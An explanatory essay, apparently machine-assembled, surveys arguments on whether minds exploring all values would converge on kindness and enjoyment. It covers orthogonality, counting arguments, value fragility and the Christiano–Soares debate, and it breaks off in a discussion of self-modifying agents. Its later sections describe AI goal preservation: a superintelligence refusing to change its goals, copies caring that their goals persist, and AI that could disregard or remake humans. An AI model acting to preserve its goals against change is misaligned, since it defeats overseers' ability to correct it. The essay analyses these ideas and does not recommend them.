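# Would minds that explore every possible value end up valuing kindness and enjoyment?

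## What exactly is claimed, and what would have to be true?

Convergence about values is the idea that different minds would come to care about the same things if they learned enough and thought for long enough. In one hopeful version, minds far more capable than human ones, able to examine every possible set of values and adopt any of them, would all eventually care about kindness and enjoyment. The idea belongs partly to metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and what could make them true, and partly to speculation about the far future. It also matters in debates about superintelligent machines, because people would not need to make a machine kind if it would become kind on its own.

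### Values we cannot yet grasp

The picture of a large unexplored space owes much to transhumanism, a movement that favours using technology to carry human beings past their biological limits. In *Transhumanist Values*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) argues that the thoughts, feelings and activities open to humans are probably a tiny part of what is possible, "a minute subspace" of what physics permits. A chimpanzee isn't intelligent enough to understand human ambitions or philosophy, and we may be just as unable to understand those of "posthumans", beings with vastly greater capacities than ours. We live seven or eight decades and perceive through a handful of senses, and our genes seem largely to fix how happy we usually feel. Some of what lies beyond those limits may be extremely valuable.

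Bostrom's case for this is modest. He writes that if Beethoven or Goethe had stayed healthy until today, they might have turned into rigid old grumps, or they might have reached a maturity we can barely imagine. Nobody can rule out the better outcome, and Bostrom thinks that possibility is reason enough to try to find out.

His space contains modes of being: ways of living, sensing, relating and thinking. The convergence argument concerns a different space, the value space, which contains everything a possible mind could care about and every way of weighting those things. A mind could try out a thousand new senses and still want exactly what it wanted before, and its wants could also change while its senses stayed the same. The two spaces connect only if a mind learns something from living in a new way that changes what it cares about.

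Bostrom makes that connection with a theory from the philosopher David Lewis. In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, Lewis (1999) defines values roughly as the things we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He lists what this definition leaves unspecified: what attitude valuing is, what sort of thing can be a value, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and whether the link between value and disposition is necessary. Bostrom's paraphrase fills in the main ones. On his version, your values are exactly those things that you would want to want once you were fully acquainted with them and thinking as clearly as you could.

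Because the definition requires wanting to want something, a smoker who wants a cigarette but wishes she didn't does not value smoking. The definition also covers things a person would want to want only once acquainted with them. A woman deaf from birth may have no wish for music and no wish to acquire one, but music is already among her values if hearing it would make her want to want it. Bostrom concludes that some posthuman values may already be ours because of our present dispositions, though we are too limited to appreciate them. Exploring them would therefore not mean giving up what we care about.

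None of this implies that every mind would endorse the same things. Lewis defines values relative to a "we", which can be a group or a single person. For a mind with very different dispositions, his definition may yield very different values, and Lewis admits some discomfort at how close his theory comes to making values depend on how we happen to be. The unsigned draft *Should we expect moral convergence?* surveys views on convergence among philosophers in this tradition. According to the draft, Lewis would like to avoid a separate set of values for each agent but leaves open whether he can. Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem*, thinks we have reason for some confidence that fully rational creatures would converge in their desires. David Sobel thinks convergence unlikely but still holds an idealising theory. One can therefore accept an idealising theory and either expect convergence or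 doubt it.

The theory also includes no claim about kindness. Smith (1989), writing for the same symposium as Lewis, notes that Lewis means to analyse value in general, whereas Smith's own subject is moral rightness. A passion for chess could pass Lewis's test as easily as concern for strangers. And the test concerns what a mind would endorse if it met certain conditions, which it may never meet.

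Bostrom lists the well-being of all sentience, including artificial and extraterrestrial minds, in his table of transhumanist values. He presents it as a commitment for transhumanists to hold. He wants people to start encouraging such broad sympathies now, before the human species begins to branch out in different directions, which suggests he doesn't expect them to develop on their own.

### Terms

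A final value is something a mind cares about for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. Final values are easy to confuse with means because minds with different final values want many of the same means. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies the long-term effects of advanced AI, gives health as an example. Some people think that only pleasure makes a life go well, and others think that getting what you want does. Both groups agree that health is usually good for you, though neither values it for itself. They could start to disagree once they have all the health they can use and the technology to pursue their final values directly.

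Kindness here means caring for its own sake about how things go for other beings, judged either by their own values or by their welfare. Treating customers well because they will come back is instrumental cooperation, which lasts as long as it is profitable. Enjoyment means experience that feels good to the one who has it. A chess program chooses moves using a numerical score, but that gives no reason to think a high score feels like anything to the program. A claim that all minds would value enjoyment has to be about the feeling, since nearly any goal-directed system has something like the score.

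An idealisation is a specified way of improving a mind's values, such as giving the mind full information, having it think clearly or letting it reflect for a very long time. Global convergence means that, under some idealisation, all minds reach the same values whatever values they start with. Local convergence means that minds reach the same values if their starting values are similar enough. Forethought makes this distinction by asking whether aliens and AIs would come to agree with humans, or whether humans would agree only with one another.

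Let *V* be the value space, and let *r*(*v*) be the values that a mind starting at *v* would hold after idealisation. An idealising theory such as Lewis's uses something like *r*(*v*) to define what is valuable for that mind. Global convergence is the further claim that *r*(*v*) is the same point *v\** for every *v* in *V*. Local convergence restricts this claim to a region around some starting point. The region from which minds reach *v\** is its basin of attraction, so global convergence means that the basin is the whole of *V*.

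Writing *r*(*v*) assumes that a mind's starting values determine its final ones. The computer engineer Wei Dai doubts whether that holds even for one person. In *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, he considers the possibility that reflection is so sensitive to small things that your final values depend on the order in which you met the philosophical arguments, or on whether you had coffee before you started. If so, your reflection has no single result.

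### The argument in five premises

The convergence argument has no canonical text. People who find it plausible tend to state the part that interests them and assume the rest. Written out, it needs at least these premises:

1. Sufficiently capable minds will examine values other than their own.
2. Examining other values can change what a mind cares about for its own sake.
3. The changes lead to one end point from any start.
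4. That end point includes kindness and enjoyment.
5. The kindness covers beings unlike the mind itself and weaker than it.

Capable minds will be curious about other values in at least one sense, because any mind that deals with other minds has an interest in knowing what they want. But a general can study the enemy's aims without considering whether to adopt them, and the argument requires something closer to considering adoption. Forethought doubts that people much want to do this. Politicians choose advisers who broadly share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out, but seldom whether it is mistaken. People with superintelligent advisers might do the same.

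Philosophers have long disputed whether examination can change final values. *What might superintelligences value?*, a 2015 post on Oxford University Press's blog, describes the two sides as followers of David Hume and followers of Immanuel Kant. Humeans hold that learning about the world tells you how to satisfy your desires but gives you no reason to replace them. According to the post, Kantians hold that some things are worth wanting and that knowledge should make the desires of rational beings converge. Everyday changes of mind don't settle the matter. A man who reaches for a glass of gin and learns that it contains petrol stops wanting the glass, but he has only corrected a false belief about a means. The argument requires a mind that learns something and adopts a new final value without making such a correction.

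The boldest of the five claims is that every mind would end up with the same values. It is easily confused with the weaker claim that each mind would eventually settle on some values, which could differ from one mind to another. Wei Dai lists this as one of his alternatives: reflection converges for each person, so that each can speak of their real values, but different people arrive at different ones. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Ben Goertzel (2004) asks a similar question about a "Transcension", his word for a fundamental change that technology brings to life and mind. He considers three possibilities. Many different states could follow, and our choices now may help select among them. Everything may settle into the same state whatever we do. Or humans may enter a domain that other minds already occupy, where how they arrived makes little difference. Goertzel, an AI researcher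 with considerable sympathy for the cosmic view, wrote that he had no idea how to assess the odds.

The conclusion could hold even if minds ended up with many different sets of values, as long as every set included some care for others. In one of Wei Dai's alternatives, for example, most intelligent beings can discover moral facts and find them motivating, but only with part of their minds, so they end up with shared moral values alongside private ones. A defender of the argument would do better to adopt this weaker version, but would still need to explain why every mind would come to value kindness in particular.

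Convergence alone cannot be that reason, since minds might agree on something unpleasant or empty. *Should we expect moral convergence?* calls one such case the "power convergence hypothesis", on which a wide variety of civilisations end up with values geared towards economic strength, technological power or sheer numbers. Kindness and enjoyment can also exist separately, so the premise needs an argument for each. A mind might value only its own pleasure, or care for others while feeling nothing itself.

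The last premise, about outsiders and the weak, is the one most often left unstated, and it may matter most for human beings. In *Varieties of Doom*, the writer John David Pressman reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, has described a good future as "conscious beings who care about each other who are having fun". This description doesn't require the beings to care about anyone else. It could be fully satisfied by a successor species Pressman imagines, which resembles us in temperament, kills us and goes on to settle the universe. Pressman regards the killing as an atrocity but still values that future at perhaps 70 per cent of one in which humans settle the universe themselves.

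Valuing enjoyment would protect humans no more than valuing mutual care would. Goertzel considers a principle of "Joyous Growth", under which minds should maximise happiness together with the amount and complexity of pattern in the universe. He concedes that the human race would probably not survive in a universe that ran on this principle, since we are far from maximally happy. This is partly why he adds respect for choice.

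Each of the five claims depends on the ones before it. If someone gives each claim an 80 per cent chance of being true, granted all the earlier ones, the chance that all five are true is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent. The 80 per cent is only an illustration, but a person could find every step likely and still think the whole argument will probably fail. Even if it does fail, such minds might end up valuing kindness for some other reason.

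### Which minds, and how surely?

"Minds would converge on kindness" can mean several things, and people on opposite sides of the dispute are often discussing different ones.

The strongest version of the claim covers every possible mind. Yudkowsky argued against this version in his 2008 essay *No Universally Compelling Arguments*. According to a summary that MinibearRex (2012) posted to the forum LessWrong, minds are physical processes, so in principle one can specify a mind that draws any conclusion in response to any argument. No argument could then persuade every mind. A single counterexample is enough to refute a claim about every possible mind, and surely at least one is possible. A defender can reply that a mind built to ignore arguments isn't free to explore, so the claim never included it. That seems fair up to a point. But if the defender excludes every mind that fails to become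 kind, on the ground that it must have explored badly, the claim becomes true by definition and is no longer a prediction.

A claim about *most* minds can tolerate exceptions. In Wei Dai's most optimistic alternative, most intelligent beings in the multiverse share similar preferences because there are facts about what one should prefer, and the species that build great civilisations tend to discover them. Minds that want only to make paperclips occasionally appear, but they stay marginal or are taken over by more sophisticated ones. Whether a claim about "most" minds is true depends on how they are counted. One could count every physically possible design, count only those that evolution and engineering are likely to produce, or weight each mind by the power it ends up with. Kindness might be rare among all possible designs but common when minds are weighted by power.

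Minds that descend from humans are a narrower class. In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Yudkowsky draws humanity as a tiny dot inside a sphere of all possible minds. A wider ellipse around the dot holds transhuman minds, which would still be people as we understand people, and around that lies everything such minds might grow up into. Convergence among human descendants would be local, starting from the dot. Bostrom's borrowing from Lewis could support no more than this, even if the rest of the argument held. It is unclear who counts as a descendant. Pressman includes machines that began by training on human culture, but someone who defines descent by biology or by continuity with a human brain would not.

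The weakest claim is that *some* minds would explore the range of possible values and end up caring about kindness and enjoyment. Hardly anyone denies this. Plenty of people have read widely about other ways of life and remained kind, and it is hard to see why a more capable mind couldn't do the same. But even if the claim is true, any particular mind we meet might not care about kindness or enjoyment.

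Whichever of these is meant, "inevitably" also requires that a mind reach kindness whatever it examines first and whatever accidents befall it, and that it stay there afterwards. A pattern that a changing system tends to fall into from a wide variety of starting conditions is called an attractor. In the strict mathematical sense, as Goertzel describes it, the system never leaves an attractor once it has entered. He also allows for "probabilistic attractors", which are only very likely to persist or which shift slowly over time. If kindness is an attractor of this looser kind, a mind that explores for long enough might leave it, and "inevitably" is the wrong word even if kind minds are common at any given moment.

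The claim that kindness is certain is stronger than the claim that it is certain *if* a mind explores freely, because it also requires every mind to explore. *Should we expect moral convergence?* restricts its hypothesis to "sufficiently good" civilisations, those that over the next thousand years avoid extinction, irreversible collapse and dictatorship by an AI. This restriction is sensible, but it means the hypothesis could be true even if most civilisations never converged.

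### Why anyone believes it

People have defended the premises in several ways. One argument appeals to reason. If there are truths about what is worth wanting, minds that reason well enough may discover them, as they discover mathematical truths, and change their desires to match. The *What might superintelligences value?* post sketches a version in which minds that seek to understand the universe discover a God or a cosmic purpose and give up their former inclinations for it, though it warns that such a purpose might have no place for us.

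Another argument is based on experiencing feelings directly. According to the draft on moral convergence, "once you experience certain states, you see that they're good", and a morally motivated mind will then want more of them wherever they occur. The philosopher David Pearce has developed a related idea about joy and suffering at length.

The remaining route relies on cooperative minds doing better among other minds than uncooperative ones. Theories that ground morality in bargains between self-interested agents are on the same draft's list of views that might strongly predict convergence. In Pressman's gentler variant, minds that like to have fun will want to have it together, and they will have to treat one another decently for the games to be worth joining. He grants that this is "not quite the same thing as kindness".

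The view opposed to all of these is that kindness is an accident of human history. Pressman, who doubts some of its implications, reconstructs it in full. On this view, kindness and intelligence go together to some extent in humans because natural selection made our ancestors kind through kinship and social life, and a mind with a different origin would lack that history. The LessWrong essay *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* extends the point to the most generous human wishes, such as the wish that alien minds get the alien satisfactions they want. Those wishes feel less parochial than a taste for vanilla ice cream, but their breadth doesn't make them compelling to a mind that lacks them. Gillis (2016), in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, identifies the general form of this view as the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined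 with more or less any final goal. Gillis grants its supporters at the outset that the space of possible minds is very big.

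## How large is the space of possible values, and how common is kindness in it?

Bostrom (2012) introduced the name "orthogonality thesis" in *The Superintelligent Will*. He pictures possible minds as points on a graph, with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, and nearly every point stands for a mind that could exist. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A mind could have any amount of that skill and want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long, but neither exception rules out a highly intelligent mind that cares about nobody.

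One objection to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent mind would form beliefs about what is good, and that these beliefs would move it to act. Bostrom first replies with the Humean view that beliefs alone cannot motivate anyone. But the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. A mind might have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or it might be extremely intelligent and never form those beliefs. Someone might also build a powerful planning system so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire.

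Bostrom's thesis is also about intelligence, not rationality. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pains and pleasures except those on Tuesdays, and so would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be an excellent planner. Bostrom treats moral facts the same way. Even if every fully rational mind would grasp them and act on them, a superb planner might lack the faculty needed to grasp them. This makes the thesis easier to defend, but it also means the thesis doesn't refute the view that kindness comes from intelligence together with some further capacity.

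### Possible, no harder, or likely

People use the orthogonality thesis to support claims of very different strength. The weakest claim is that intelligent minds with strange or unkind goals are possible. Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, argues for this by supposing that powerful aliens offer us a galaxy's worth of resources for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble working out how to make many paperclips. We would also eat, do science and plan ahead, since all of that would help us make more. If a mind can do this reasoning for pay, he argues, there can be a mind that does the same reasoning because it wants paperclips.

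Yudkowsky also defends a stronger claim, that such a mind would involve no difficulties beyond those of the goal itself. It wouldn't need to be twisted or inefficient, or to have a blind spot that kept it from noticing how pointless paperclips are. He says the claim would be false if wanting paperclips required some defect in a mind's ability to reflect, and so left it less capable than a mind that made them for pay.

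That claim concerns how well the finished mind would work, and engineers might still find some minds much harder to produce than others. Bostrom notes that his thesis doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence a goal of our choosing, and he thinks a machine that counts sand would be easier to build than one with human-like values. If kindness is complicated, this difference in difficulty makes kind minds less likely to be built.

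Even if unkind minds are possible and can be efficient, it doesn't follow that intelligent minds will probably be unkind, which is a much stronger claim. The word "orthogonal" makes the two claims easy to confuse, since statisticians often use it to mean "uncorrelated". Suppose that 99 of every 100 superintelligent minds that ever exist are kind. The hundredth would still show that unkind ones are possible, and it might run just as efficiently as the others. Yudkowsky makes a similar point when he writes that orthogonality leaves open whether any researcher would want to build a paperclip maximiser or a nice machine.

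### From the size of the space to a probability

People often start from the number of possible minds when they argue that unkind minds are likely. In Yudkowsky's version, it takes a million bits to specify a mind, so there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and a claim that *some* mind has a certain property has that many chances to be true. He grants that this is a very generic argument. It supports the existence of kind minds just as well as unkind ones.

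To know how common kind values are, and not just that they exist, we need a probability measure, which gives each region of value space the chance that a mind's values fall in it. If *K* is the region of kind values and *μ* is the measure, the chance that a mind is kind is *μ*(*K*). We can't work out *μ*(*K*) from the size of the whole space.

Suppose kindness requires exactly the right settings of 1,000 of the million bits. That leaves 2^999,000 kind minds, a number with about 300,000 digits. If a fair coin flip sets each bit, the chance that a mind is kind is 2^-1,000, or roughly one in 10^301. But if a process produces minds from the same space and gets each of the 1,000 bits right 9,999 times out of 10,000, independently of the rest, the chance is 0.9999^1,000, or about 90 per cent.

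Someone who argues from size alone is assuming something like the coin-flips. The post *counting arguments in ai safety* sets out the usual argument, which is that only a tiny part of the space of goals is compatible with human survival, so we should expect a machine's goals to fall outside it unless we have a good reason to think otherwise. Belrose and Pope, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), object that this depends on the principle of indifference, the rule that possible outcomes are equally likely when we know of no reason to favour any of them. The rule gives contradictory answers depending on how we divide up the outcomes. Kindness gets a probability of one half if we divide minds into kind and unkind, one third if we divide them into kind, indifferent and cruel, and almost nothing if we divide them by the settings of 1,000 bits.

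Belrose and Pope support this with a case in which counting gives very wrong predictions. Researchers trained a neural network to add four-digit numbers, using 992 example sums. About 10^430,096,561 functions fit all of those examples, and nearly all of them give wrong answers to most other sums. Going by that count, one would expect the network to memorise its examples and fail on everything else, but such networks do learn to handle sums they haven't seen. Networks can also learn bad solutions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for failing on new data, and produced some that were nearly perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on anything else. Ordinary training passes close to solutions like these but ends up at better ones.

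The example shows that a count can mislead, but it doesn't show that kindness is likely. The 992 sums all had correct answers, and addition is a simple rule that fits them. It is less clear what would take the place of those answers and that rule when a mind acquires its values. Also, someone who knew nothing about how training works would have been sensible to take the risk of memorisation seriously. Evidence about the training process changed the estimate, and we have no such evidence for most of the minds in the convergence argument.

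*μ*(*K*) measures how common kindness is among the values minds start with, but the convergence argument is about the values they end up with. That argument depends on the probability that a mind starts in kindness's basin of attraction. If every mind converged on kindness, that probability would be 1 even if only one mind in 10^301 started out kind. Rarity at the start therefore can't refute convergence by itself. But if reflection leaves values roughly as they were, kind minds will be about as rare at the end as at the start.

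### The case that kindness is rare

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), the best-known pessimistic essay on this subject, Yudkowsky claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless minds with a detailed inheritance from human morality shape it. He doesn't object to strange beings with pleasures he could never understand, and expects them if things go right. He fears that without the inheritance the future will be dull.

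Yudkowsky makes his case by imagining minds that have nearly all of human value but lack one part. A mind without boredom might replay its single best experience until the end of time. A mind that wanted the feelings humans enjoy, but didn't care whether they corresponded to anything real, might keep feeling that it had just helped a friend when there was no friend. A mind that cared about everything except subjective experience might make real discoveries that nobody was there to enjoy, although he isn't certain that such a mind is possible.

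In effect, Yudkowsky treats some parts of human value as multiplying rather than adding. Suppose there are ten such parts and we score a future from 0 to 1 on each. A mind that gets nine parts perfectly right and misses the tenth entirely would produce a future worth 0.9 if we average the scores, but worth nothing if we multiply them. He thinks more than one part of human value behaves like this, though not every part.

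Fragility in this sense is different from the rarity of kindness. The mind without boredom may be perfectly kind and enjoy itself greatly, so it would satisfy the conclusion of the convergence argument even though its future looks worthless to Yudkowsky. His scenarios therefore mainly concern whether kindness and enjoyment would be *enough*. They are also thought experiments, not forecasts. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say it is implausible that only the preference for novelty would be missing, because engineers who could get everything else right would almost surely have the skill to stop the machine before they finished the job.

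Yudkowsky's account of where human values came from bears more directly on rarity. In 2009 he wrote that the standard by which we would judge a change in values to be an improvement exists physically in our brains "and our brains alone". In *Human Values Are Contingent*, another part of the supplement, he and Soares suggest that our ancestors predicted one another by using their own brains as models, so that seeing someone else in pain came to hurt a little. Our ancestors also lived in tribes where they needed allies, but they weren't yet clever enough to handle alliances by explicit calculation, so evolution gave them feelings as a shortcut. Friendship, romantic love and love of family blurred together into a more general goodwill.

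Other accidents were cultural. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be unhistorical to deny that Christian universalism, the belief that God made all people and that they have equal standing before him, helped to end most slavery. That belief may have spread partly because it obliged Christians to send out missionaries. Yudkowsky and Soares would like to think that humanity could have come to universal concern another way, but they point out that it didn't, and that there is little evidence on whether a society can stay universalist for a century or two without such a religion.

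A species with a different history might not have developed kindness. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who were good at mathematics before they began to live in large groups, and who knew by instinct that one individual shared 50 percent of their ancestry and another 12.5 percent. Such aliens might form alliances based on kinship or explicit agreement and never develop a fellow feeling that could extend to anyone. Aliens as closely related to each other as ants in a colony might not need a general sense of alliance either. Yudkowsky and Soares write that they would be saddened, "not shocked", to find that only 1 percent of alien species cared about beings unlike themselves, though they don't offer that figure as a prediction. They think kindness is much more likely to appear in an alien society than to arise spontaneously in an AI.

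A simple calculation shows why a history full of accidents seems to make kindness rare. If a trait needs *k* independent things to go right, each with a probability of one half, the chance of the trait is 2^-*k*. That is one in 1,024 for ten requirements and about one in a million for twenty. A chance of 1 per cent corresponds to between six and seven requirements, which is not many for a history that runs from primate brains to Christian missions.

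But the requirements probably aren't independent. Living in groups may make it more likely that a species needs allies, that its members try to read each other's feelings, and that they argue about how to treat one another. If the first of ten requirements has a chance of one half, and each later one has a 90 per cent chance once the earlier ones are in place, all ten occur about 19 per cent of the time, nearly 200 times as often as with independent coin-flips. Dependence can also make the true figure lower than 2^-*k*. A species clever enough to build a civilisation early may, for that reason, never need the emotional shortcuts.

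The calculation also assumes that there is only one route to kindness. Insects, birds and bats evolved wings separately, so someone who listed every event that produced a sparrow's wing would greatly underestimate how often flight evolves. If there were 100 independent routes to kindness, each needing ten coin-flips, the chance that a species took at least one would be about 9 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the human route is surely not the only one, but nobody knows how many others there are.

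### A little kindness in a messy mind

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the most detailed reply to this way of thinking in a 2023 exchange with Soares, in the comments on the essay *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. Christiano thought Soares and Yudkowsky seemed too confident that an AI would have practically no broad concern for others, though he didn't dispute that such concern has to come from somewhere. He defended what can be called trace kindness, a very small but non-zero weight on the good of other beings. More exactly, he asked what share of its resources a mind would spend on helping weak existing creatures get what they want.

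Even a very small share of resources spent on kindness could matter a great deal, since a billionth of the Sun's output is about twice the sunlight that falls on the Earth. Christiano thinks humans collectively would spend much more than a millionth of their resources on protecting the preferences of weaker beings, even though we also kill animals when we benefit from it. He took Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90 per cent sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. Humans are the only example we have of a highly intelligent mind, and he found it odd to be so confident that the next example would be at least a million times less kind.

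Christiano mainly objects that such estimates rest on guesses about how minds form. Yudkowsky had listed around ten features of human history that encouraged kindness, such as trading favours and using empathy to understand others. Christiano saw no argument that humans had been unusually lucky in these respects. If ten separate features each push a species towards kindness, other species will probably have some helpful features of their own, and a long list makes it less likely that humans are an extreme case.

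The disagreement is partly about whether all the features are required for kindness or merely help. In the earlier example of ten independent coin-flips, the chance of kindness is about 0.1 per cent if it needs all ten features, but about 95 per cent if any three are enough. We can't learn which is closer to the truth from the history of how humans became kind, because it shows which features were present in the one case we know, not which could have been missing.

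He also thinks it matters that minds can be messy. Humans have a huge and untidy collection of preferences, and the more separate preferences a mind has, the more likely it is that at least one is kind, even if kind preferences are extremely rare. If a mind has a million independent preferences and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being kind, the chance that at least one is kind is 1 − (1 − 10^-6)^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent.

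Independence is as doubtful here as it was in the calculation that made kindness look rare, because all the preferences in one mind come from the same brain or training process. If the million preferences fall into 1,000 families, and the members of each family are kind or unkind together, there are only 1,000 separate chances and the probability drops to about 0.1 per cent. If all million are kind or unkind together, it is one in a million. Christiano himself made his argument conditional on this point, saying that the odds are better the less correlated the preferences are.

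The answer also depends heavily on the one-in-a-million figure, which is invented. With a million independent preferences, a chance of one in 100,000 for each makes some kindness almost certain, while a chance of one in a billion makes the probability of any kindness about one in a thousand. So Christiano's argument can't establish that trace kindness is likely, but it does count strongly against being sure that trace kindness is absent, which was his aim. He thought the arguments on the other side might bring the chance down to about 50 per cent or somewhat lower, but not to nearly zero.

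Christiano argues that any evolved species about to build a powerful AI, whatever that species was like, would want to know whether the AI would be kind to it. This is a good answer to the suspicion that we ask about kindness only because we happen to have it. But it adds no evidence about how common kindness is, because we still have only one example, ourselves.

Christiano conceded one argument to Yudkowsky. Evolution shaped human motives before our ancestors were very clever and has had little time to change them since, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable. If kindness makes the AI do worse at the tasks it trains on, the training will eventually remove it. But Christiano thinks this happens only where kindness is a real disadvantage, and AI training often rewards systems for being kind to people, or at least for appearing kind.

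Soares replied that a trace preference of this sort may not be a preference for what we call kindness, because there are many ways to "satisfy the preferences" of a weaker being. A mind might grant every wish people made and let them ruin themselves. If it met a baby, it would have to decide whether satisfying the baby's preferences meant letting the baby grow up. Soares doubts that even humans have the simple kind of care Christiano describes. He suspects that if we came across a young alien civilisation, we would try to teach it the meaning of friendship instead of just giving it what it wanted.

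Christiano thought this made ordinary decency look much harder than it is. If people try to help some creatures and the creatures hate the help, people usually try something else, and they can also leave the creatures alone. They can notice that a species doesn't want to die without working out what it would want after ideal reflection. In response, Soares became somewhat more inclined to think that an AI with arbitrary drives might keep humans alive and change them to suit itself, though he didn't find this comforting.

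In the If Anyone Builds It supplement, he and Yudkowsky suppose for the sake of argument that an AI acquires millions or billions of preferences, including one for free people getting what they want. They argue that its other preferences would interfere with that one. Many people who want to conserve nature would remove the mosquitoes that kill children if they could, and an AI that wanted to conserve humans might likewise change them to suit its other preferences. Or it might give all animals nearly equal weight and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

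If only one in ten of the preferences that look kind would do any good to the beings they concern, the 63 per cent chance calculated above falls to about 10 per cent. If only one in a thousand would, it falls to 0.1 per cent. Some of Soares's cases arguably count as kindness on the definition used here, since a mind that grants foolish wishes may sincerely care about people getting what they want. But a mind that remakes people to its own taste doesn't care about them in that sense, however much effort it spends on them.

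Yudkowsky makes a blunter version of the same argument. In a question-and-answer session with the podcast Bankless, he agrees that an AI would need to care about us only slightly to spare us. But he thinks making it care slightly is as hard as making it care completely, just as a computer that ran Windows 11 for only a tiny fraction of the time would still need all of the Windows 11 software. The comparison is persuasive if caring about others is as intricate as Windows and has to be specified in full, but much less so if caring is closer to a simple idea that a mind already has once it understands other agents. Soares thought this was probably one source of his disagreement with Christiano, who seemed to him to see the human way of caring about others as simple or natural.

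### Similar pictures of the world, different goals

Research on neural networks gives some support to the view that minds vary less in practice than in theory. In *Varieties of Doom*, Pressman points out that networks above a certain scale learn similar internal representations, even when they are trained on different tasks or types of data. Researchers can now translate between two networks' representations without matched examples. Yudkowsky had suggested that two AI designs might be less like each other than you are like a petunia. Pressman replies that this may be true of theoretical designs, but it hasn't been true of the networks people have actually trained on data about the same universe.

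This is evidence about the measure, since it suggests that training tends to lead to a small part of the space of possible minds. But the similarity is in how networks represent the world, and Pressman concedes that this leaves their goals free. Two networks can share a description of the world and use it for different tasks, just as a nurse and a con artist may understand equally well what frightens an elderly patient but use that knowledge differently. The space of possible goals therefore remains vast and still includes the paperclip maximiser.

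How much Pressman concedes here depends on whether goals are separable from the rest of a mind. Belrose and Pope think they mostly aren't. They quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that full separation is inefficient because a system has to keep information that is useless for its present goal in case another goal needs it. In their view, the goals we attribute to an AI are descriptions of patterns in its behaviour, and those patterns come from its training data. A network that learned from kind people might then learn kindness while learning what people are like. But human writing also contains a lot of cruelty, and Belrose and Pope leave open which patterns would dominate in situations unlike the training data.

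Even if intelligence constrains goals, it may not push them toward kindness. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) accepts that strange minds are possible but argues that a mind that kept improving itself would not stay tied to a crude goal like making paperclips. Such a mind would have to keep reinterpreting "paperclip" as its understanding of physics changed, and it would face rivals that pursued greater capability directly. The author admits that a machine with a crude goal might win early and shut out its competitors. Otherwise, the author expects the successful minds to value intelligence for its own sake and thinks they could well be "utterly indifferent to whether we survive".

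## Would a mind that explores other values ever adopt them, and would it stop at one place?

Kind minds could be rare at first but become common later if examining other values made unkind minds kind. Whether that would happen depends partly on what "examining" means. A mind can study a value from outside, the way a historian works out what a medieval monk would have done with an inheritance. It can simulate someone who holds the value, reproducing the monk's reasoning and perhaps his feelings in a walled-off part of itself. Or it can adopt the value, so that the monk's priorities govern what it does afterward. The convergence argument requires minds to adopt values, but a mind could study every value it can describe, simulate many of them and adopt none.

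Gillis doubts that people can simulate another person's values without adopting some of them. When we imagine another person's point of view, we use the same network of neurons that holds our own, and Gillis suggests that bits of it leak out and become part of us. If other minds work the same way, wide exploration will change them whether they want it to or not. But a machine could run each simulation on a separate computer and delete it afterwards, keeping only a report. Leakage is also no more likely to make a mind kinder than crueler. A detective who spends years imagining how murderers think may become more compassionate or more callous.

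### Why a mind might refuse to change

The usual argument is that a mind able to rewrite its own values would nearly always decide not to. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, explains the reasoning using a superintelligent machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Something prompts the machine to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Because it hasn't changed yet, it judges both goals by how many paperclips would result. A future self that cared about ecosystems would make very few, so the machine keeps the goal it has.

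This tendency is called goal preservation. Bostrom says it applies only to final goals, because a sensible mind drops its plans and subgoals whenever it finds better ones. He thinks goal preservation may matter even more to a software mind than survival does. A program that can copy itself has little reason to care whether any one copy keeps running, as long as something with the same goals does.

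The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips by some deeper measure, and switch goals. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips. Its goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal, then pursue that". He later admitted that this answer is a little circular, since it assumes that a mind can have a stable goal without such an escape clause. The convergence argument depends on minds that do have an escape clause. But the values those minds end up with depend on how they measure worthiness, and they will become kind only if that measure favours kindness.

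Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out mathematically when goal preservation holds. In their model, an agent has a utility function, which scores how well things are going. At each step the agent acts on the world and also picks the utility function it will use next. What it picks depends on how it evaluates the future. Write *u*ₜ for the utility function the agent has now, at time *t*, and *h*ₖ for everything that has happened up to a later time *k*. An agent that Everitt and colleagues call "realistic" maximises the expected value of

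Σ γ^(*k*−*t*) *u*ₜ(*h*ₖ),

where the sum runs over all times from now on and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later times less weight. It foresees that a changed self will act differently, and it scores the result by its present utility function. A "hedonistic" agent replaces *u*ₜ with *u*ₖ₊₁, so it scores each future moment by whatever utility function it will have by then.

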